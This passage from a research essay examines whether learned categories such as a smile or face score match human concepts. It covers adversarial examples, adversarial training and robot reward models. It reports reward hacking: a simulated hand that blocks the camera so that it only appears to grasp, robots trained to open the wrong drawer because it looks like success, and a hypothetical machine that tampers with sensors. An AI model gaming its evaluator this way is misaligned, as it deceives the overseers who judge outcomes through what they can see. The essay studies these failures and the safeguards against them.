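*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models "already overwhelming" and extends this to the human brain, but notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models converge to. But Gröger and colleagues (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a model's size and the way researchers combine scores from its layers can inflate the measured similarity. A deeper model has more layers to compare, so its best match tends to score higher by chance.

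*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises work by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected for this by shuffling the data to estimate how much similarity chance alone would produce. After the correction, CKA no longer rose much with model size, but neighbour overlap still did. Larger models were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

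The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it can remove a trend because of how it treats the maximum over layers, and they consider global convergence an open question. Agreement about neighbours is therefore the better-supported claim for now.

Similar architecture can also make networks look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.61, while the average was 0.86 for untrained models with random weights. The paper concludes that training made the models less similar and that much of the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. This evidence is limited because it comes from language models and CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable, but comparing trained networks with untrained ones is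 a sensible precaution.

Philosophers have also suggested, in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that models may appear to agree partly because of random or spurious correlations. The surviving neighbour overlap is fairly good evidence that random correlations don't explain the agreement, but it doesn't rule out a misleading cue that is really in the data. Two networks trained on the hospital X-rays described earlier could both learn to recognise the metal token, and they would then agree closely with each other.

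Most vision models gave the same answer to the fox, starfish and cat triplet, and it was not the human one. Agreement between models therefore doesn't imply agreement with people, and more capable models need not match people better. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements, while its training data and objective had a much larger effect. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. In the later AligNet experiments, the largest of three ImageNet classifiers did worst on the broad triplets before the extra training.

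The importance of data gives some support to a weaker kind of convergence. People took the photographs and wrote the captions that many networks learn from, choosing subjects and words that matter to people. Networks trained on enough of this material may well acquire human-like categories. That would be useful for a designer, but it would be weak evidence for Wentworth's claim that the world itself leads different learners to those categories, because human choices shaped the data.

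Any finding of convergence also applies to a particular range of inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can produce the same neighbours on one set of inputs and different ones elsewhere. Feather's metamers may be an example. Like people, other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers, and their performance predicted people's fairly well. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks do not. These peculiarities are easy to miss on photographs.

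Even if a network shared all of our concepts, its designer would still have to choose among them. "Smile", "person", "drawing" and "cheerful picture" are all natural enough that many learners would find them, and the last includes the smiley. If Wentworth is right, an engineer may need only a few examples to point to one of these concepts, because a good learner would have few sensible candidates to consider. But the three human smiles in Yudkowsky's first dataset are examples of both "smiling person" and "cheerful picture", and a machine rewarded for producing either could mass-produce it.

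## What a system produces when it maximises a learned face or smile score

A search program found the metamers described earlier, which nobody would come across in a photo collection. Something similar can happen whenever a system's task is to raise a classifier's score, because nothing restricts it to the kinds of pictures used to train and test the classifier. Researchers have studied the results both with programs that edit pixels and with robots that move objects in front of a camera.

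### Gradient ascent on an image

To train a network, engineers compute how its error would change if each weight rose slightly, then adjust the weights to reduce the error. As Zack M. Davis explains in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), the same calculation works on the pixels if the weights stay fixed. A program computes how a class score would change if each pixel value rose slightly, and moves every value in the direction that raises the score:

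x ← x + η ∇ₓ s(x)

Here x is the list of pixel values, s(x) is the class score, ∇ₓ s(x) is the list of the score's derivatives with respect to each pixel value, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats the step many times. This method, called gradient ascent, also produced the pictures for the curve detectors, but there it maximised a neuron's activation instead of a class score.

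For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so gradient ascent on the repaired rule from the three-feature example would end at the eyeless strip of skin. No term in the formula measures whether the picture still resembles a photograph. The labels constrain the score near the training pictures, but further away the score depends on how the network happens to extend its rule. If the score keeps rising in some direction, the program keeps going that way, even beyond the range where anyone has checked the category.

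A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1, and the smile score is a weighted sum of them in which every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15 points. A person would hardly notice the change, but if the scores of smiles and frowns usually differ by a few points, it would make a photograph of a frown score as a smile. Inputs altered like this are called adversarial examples.

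If nothing limits how much a system can change an image, the result may be unrecognisable to people. In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues produced such images, which networks assigned to familiar classes with high confidence. Those networks are long out of date, but the 2023 metamer experiments found a related weakness in much newer ones.

### Errors that survive near-perfect accuracy

Davis discusses two explanations for how a classifier can be right about almost every photograph and still have such inputs close by. Both may be partly true.

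Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks use fine patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. They trained a network only on adversarial examples, such as pictures of birds altered to be classified as bicycles and labelled "bicycle", and vice versa. The network still performed well on unaltered test pictures, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. If so, the classifier has learned a useful cue that its designers never intended, and is not malfunctioning.

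The other explanation is geometric. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two high-dimensional spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its boundary was wrong along most of its axes, so it assigned some points on each sphere to the other.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Let the network add up the squared coordinates of a point, each multiplied by a learned number αᵢ, and answer "outer" if the total is above 1:

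Σ αᵢ xᵢ² > 1

The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.3² = 1.69 on the outer one. The rule is correct everywhere if every αᵢ is between 1/1.69 ≈ 0.59 and 1. Suppose there are 500 dimensions, with half of the αᵢ equal to 0.4 and half equal to 1.2, so all of them are outside this range.

A random point's length is spread over all 500 dimensions, so its total is close to the average αᵢ (0.8) times the squared radius. This gives about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one. Both are on the correct side of 1 by about eight standard deviations, so random testing would almost certainly never find an error. But a point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along an axis with αᵢ = 1.2 has a total of 1.2, so the network misclassifies it as outer. The network also misclassifies a point on the outer sphere as inner if it lies along an axis with αᵢ = 0.4, because its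 total is 0.4 × 1.69 ≈ 0.68.

These errors lie on the same spheres as the training data, in places that random sampling almost never reaches but a search can easily find. Testing a smile classifier on ten million photographs could miss errors in the same way. The experiment does not show that face classifiers have boundaries of this shape, because the data were artificial and the network could only form ellipsoidal boundaries.

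### Training a classifier on the results of the search

The obvious remedy is to run the search during training and teach the network the right answer for whatever it finds. Madry and colleagues formulated this as a contest:

minimise over θ: the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, L is the error and δ is the change to the picture. An adversary looks for the change that raises the error most within the size limit ε. It takes a gradient step to raise the error and, if the change is then too large, moves back to the nearest permitted picture. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture.

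Davis reports that this made a great difference for handwritten digits. The trained network stayed accurate until the changes were quite large, and by then people could understand them. The search removed part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4, or removed the middle left of an 8 to make it a 3. Some meaningless specks remained in the pictures, and Madry and colleagues warned that other kinds of attack still worked. The method also tends to need larger networks, because classifying every small variation of a picture is harder than classifying the picture alone.

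Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo applied the method to photographs and tested the results on people. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and the largest possible difference is about 388. They trained networks to resist changes of up to 1, 3 or 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that would alter the networks' answers. These changes also altered the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of size 30 did not.

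This is good evidence that adversarial training can bring a learned category closer to the human one, even where a program has searched for disagreements. It also shows that a surprisingly small change can make people see a different animal. But the searches started from photographs and stayed fairly close to them, so we can't tell from them what an unlimited search would produce. Even if everyone recognised a smile in the picture that an adversarially trained smile classifier scored highest, the picture could still be a drawing.

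In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that learning by gradient descent would leave "squiggles" in the learned category, meaning odd inputs that a powerful intelligence could find. He also predicted that more computing power would not remove them all. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that classifying every altered picture correctly probably takes a larger network and more data, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. Davis, who does not claim expertise, thinks the experiment by Gaziv's team favours Christiano's view.

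A commenter on the essay was less convinced. Adversarial training requires a description of what the adversary may do and a correct label for whatever it finds. A slightly altered photograph keeps its original label. No such rule exists for a superintelligence that can change anything in the world, and asking people to label each outcome would be slow and would expose their own errors. This is a serious gap because the system in the smiley scenario makes new things, such as molecular smileys, rather than slightly altering photographs.

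### Whether learning faces is like learning values

The success of networks at producing faces led to a related dispute over Yudkowsky's earlier claim that human values are fragile, meaning that a machine with all but one of them might create a worthless future. For example, a machine without anything like boredom might repeat a single perfect moment for ever.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), an essay on gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense. A face without a nose hardly looks human, but networks trained on many photographs do not leave out noses. A website that generated portraits of non-existent people produced almost none with badly wrong anatomy, though Grace once saw a face made of neon green goo. She argued that people may leave out a whole component when they draw or write from memory, but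 that learning from data produces smaller errors. If a machine learned her values as well as networks have learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

Nate Soares objected that the relevant picture is the one that gets a network's highest face score, and he did not expect it to look human. He was thinking of a search for that picture, like the search Nguyen's team ran for other classes.

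Others replied that face generators do nothing of the kind. The generator behind such portraits turns a list of random numbers into a picture. During training, a second network, the discriminator, scores how real each picture looks, and the generator learns to produce pictures that pass. Once trained, the generator works alone. Setting its random numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces a perfectly ordinary face. The difference between the two procedures is

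sample: x ~ p(x)
maximise: x* = argmax s(x)

Sampling draws each picture x with probability p(x), while maximising returns the picture with the highest score. Suppose one picture in a billion is a monstrosity that the discriminator scores above every real face. A sampler would produce it about once in a billion attempts, but a perfect maximiser would produce it every time.

Soares's defenders accepted this account of generators but denied that it supported Grace's argument. They argued that people want capable machines to achieve things nobody has achieved before, which leaves no examples to sample from. To write a superb essay rather than a typical one, a machine needs a measure of quality that remains reliable while it searches for the best. On this view, pursuing a goal is more like maximising than sampling.

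Some image generators do both. Classifier guidance, a method for diffusion models, moves a picture at each step in the direction

∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(face | x)

where the first term makes the picture more typical of the training images and the second makes the classifier more certain that it shows a face. A larger w gives more influence to the classifier. One of Grace's defenders suggested that machines could plan like this, by combining a model of realistic futures with a measure of how good they are. He acknowledged that if w is too large, such planners produce plans that score higher but are less realistic. The critics answered that what keeps the result realistic also keeps it typical, which is fine for portraits but not for plans that have to be new. They predicted that the method would produce poor faces if the generator had never seen any. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

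Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI alignment researchers, wrote a longer response to Grace. They agreed that some small errors are harmless. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s and U′(s) the learned value, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε. If s* is the truly best outcome and s′ is the one with the highest learned value, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

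If the learned value is within ε of the true value for every outcome, a system that maximises it loses at most 2ε. But Jenner and Treutlein expect the learned value to be nearly perfect in situations people understand and completely wrong in a few others. Their main example is a machine that tampers with sensors so that everything appears to be fine. The people who judge the outcome see only what the sensors show, so collecting more labels from them would not correct the error. Jenner and Treutlein also wrote that generated faces prove only that a network can imitate an existing distribution.

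Grace's evidence is strong against the worry that a network will leave out an essential part of a complicated concept. It covers ordinary samples, which people can check at a glance and where a single failure does no harm. The evidence for Soares comes from searching directly for images that classifiers score highly, and is limited to the networks people have searched. One of the people who explained his objection predicted that the picture with the highest face score would look very strange, but admitted that he had not tried it. Adversarially trained networks weaken the objection somewhat, because pictures optimised for their scores look more like the intended class. They don't resolve Jenner and Treutlein's example, which depends on the difference between how things look and how they are.

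### Robots rewarded for what a camera shows

That difference already matters in robotics, where engineers often train a robot by rewarding it based on a judgement of camera images. The robot can change those images only by moving itself and the objects around it, not by setting individual pixels, so it cannot produce most noise images. It may still arrange a scene that looks right but isn't.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People compared clips of its behaviour, and the system learned its reward from their choices. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The people misjudged the clips because they relied on a single view.

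Fu and colleagues (2018) were among those who used success classifiers as rewards. Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to reward an agent for how well the camera image matched a sentence describing the task. Engineers have since trained larger vision-language models on recordings of robots so that one model can judge many tasks.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings. Each model rated how much of the task the robot had completed, from 1 to 5. The team's own 8-billion-parameter model was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model for robotics, by 0.91. The team then used two of the models to train a robot arm on two tasks. The table gives the arm's success rates in 20 attempts at each task.

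| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate reward model also trained the robot better, and in simulation the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained robot's success was 0.83. This is encouraging, but 20 attempts is few, and newer models have come out since. The rating error also doesn't measure how often a model rates a failure as a success.

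Unfamiliar settings are part of the problem. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested a model that estimates whether a robot has succeeded. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, was 95.2% on a type of robot it had trained on but 78.2% on robots and laboratories that were new to it. Before training on robot recordings, the model had scored 79.4% in the unfamiliar settings, so the training didn't help there. Its probabilities also became less reliable. Chen did not test the model as a reward.

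*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), tested 27 reward models on cases where the usual signs of success are misleading. In some, the robot makes the right movement without the intended effect, or breaks a condition of the task, such as where the object should go. In others, it achieves the result and then loses it, or the camera cannot see the decisive spot. The best models ranked complete attempts well enough to choose among them. But scores given during an attempt depended more on how far the attempt had advanced than on the actual state of the task, and no model indicated when the camera could not see the decisive spot. A reward model with one camera would probably still have trouble with the simulated hand of 2017.

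### Success and a particular failure can rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a robot trains on such scores. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from either Robometer, a vision-language model that another team had trained to judge robots, or RoboReward-8B. For comparison, some robots got their reward from the simulator, which records exactly which drawer is open. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed and opened a wrong drawer further than the middle one. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

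| Source of reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate alone would suggest that Robometer worked, and the usual test of a reward model would not have revealed the problem either. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer one, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise. In a related set of attempts, Robometer's own success test accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of the real successes.

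When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to the upper drawer, the reward model Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Opening the wrong drawer looks like success, much as a smiley looks like a human smile, and the reward model responds to that general appearance without connecting it to the drawer named in the instruction.

Their explanation uses a formula for training with a penalty on departures from the robot's original behaviour. If τ is one attempt, π₀(τ) its original probability and r(τ) its score, the best behaviour under the penalty is

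π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a very large β, the robot goes on sampling from its original behaviour. As β approaches zero, only the attempts with the highest scores remain. Grace's generators and Soares's maximiser are thus roughly at opposite ends of one scale, and a robot in training is somewhere between them.

The average scores show why both outcomes grew. The following calculation uses an arbitrary β of 0.5 and, for simplicity, assigns every attempt the average score for its kind. The score for other failures follows from the overall average of 0.32.

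| Outcome | Before | Average score | Calculated share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 47.3% |

For the right drawer, for example, the new weight is 0.172 × e^(0.64/0.5) ≈ 0.62. Dividing by 2.08, the total of all three weights, gives 29.7%. Robots trained on Robometer actually reached about 27% and 25%. With a weak push towards high scores, opening the wrong drawer only had to score higher than the average attempt, not higher than opening the right one.

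Under stronger optimisation, the ranking of the highest-scoring options matters more. In one version of the experiment, the robot could choose only among 24 fixed movements. As training concentrated on the highest-scoring ones, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and the success rate fell. Good results under mild optimisation are therefore weak evidence about what stronger optimisation of the same score will produce.

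Luo and colleagues also tested the formula on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy and tended to choose a cube by its position. They used the formula to predict that Robometer would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The formula was right in all nine studies, including seven whose results were predicted before training. The studies covered only two tasks, but correct advance predictions are much more convincing than explanations made afterwards.

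### What the safeguards achieved

Adding negative examples to the training data improves accuracy. Lee and colleagues had many recordings of success and few of failure, so they made failures by pairing successful recordings with instructions the robot had not followed and by cutting others short. This reduced the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model from 1.45 to 0.85 points. It made no real difference on a set of natural successes and failures from one type of robot, for which the training data already included real failures. RoboReward-8B had also trained on such examples and still had the wrong-drawer problem. Luo and colleagues recommend examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. They also trained a classifier for the drawer task with labels from the simulator, and it raised success without raising wrong-drawer failures.

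Another safeguard is to set a higher threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026), a project that trains robots partly in a learned simulation, found that a reward model accepted too many failures when it answered yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced the false successes. This helps with failures given a lower probability, but it can't do much about a failure that scores as high as a success, as the wrong drawer often did.

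Ensembles have a similar limit. An ensemble scores each attempt with several models and can combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest, so that an attempt has to score well with all of them. This works if the models make different mistakes. But Robometer and RoboReward-8B both scored wrong-drawer failures well above average, so combining them would probably not have helped. Adversarial examples that fool one image classifier often fool others too.

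Limiting the optimisation delayed the problem but did not solve it. At every stage Luo and colleagues checked, a robot trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often the further it had moved from its original behaviour. A stronger penalty would have reduced the failures by reducing what the robot learned, which may be acceptable for a task the robot can already do fairly well. Liang and colleagues make the related point that a reward model needs to be more faithful to the task the harder a system optimises against it.

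The most successful repair changed the pictures that the reward model scored. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place in the simulator, rendered the pictures again and scored them with Robometer. On this measure, the untrained robot's wrong-drawer failures scored 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all its attempts, so training no longer favoured them. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own reward. Wrong stacks fell to zero in the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69%. The improvement carried over to a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts after this training, compared with 24.2% after training on the ordinary Robometer score.

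The repair needs a simulator that can undo part of what the robot did, and an instruction that makes clear which objects should not count. For a system rewarded for smiling people, engineers could restore the posters, screens and drawings before scoring the scene, so that producing smileys would earn nothing. But the people would have to stay as the system had left them, so a face it had fixed in a permanent smile would still receive the full score.
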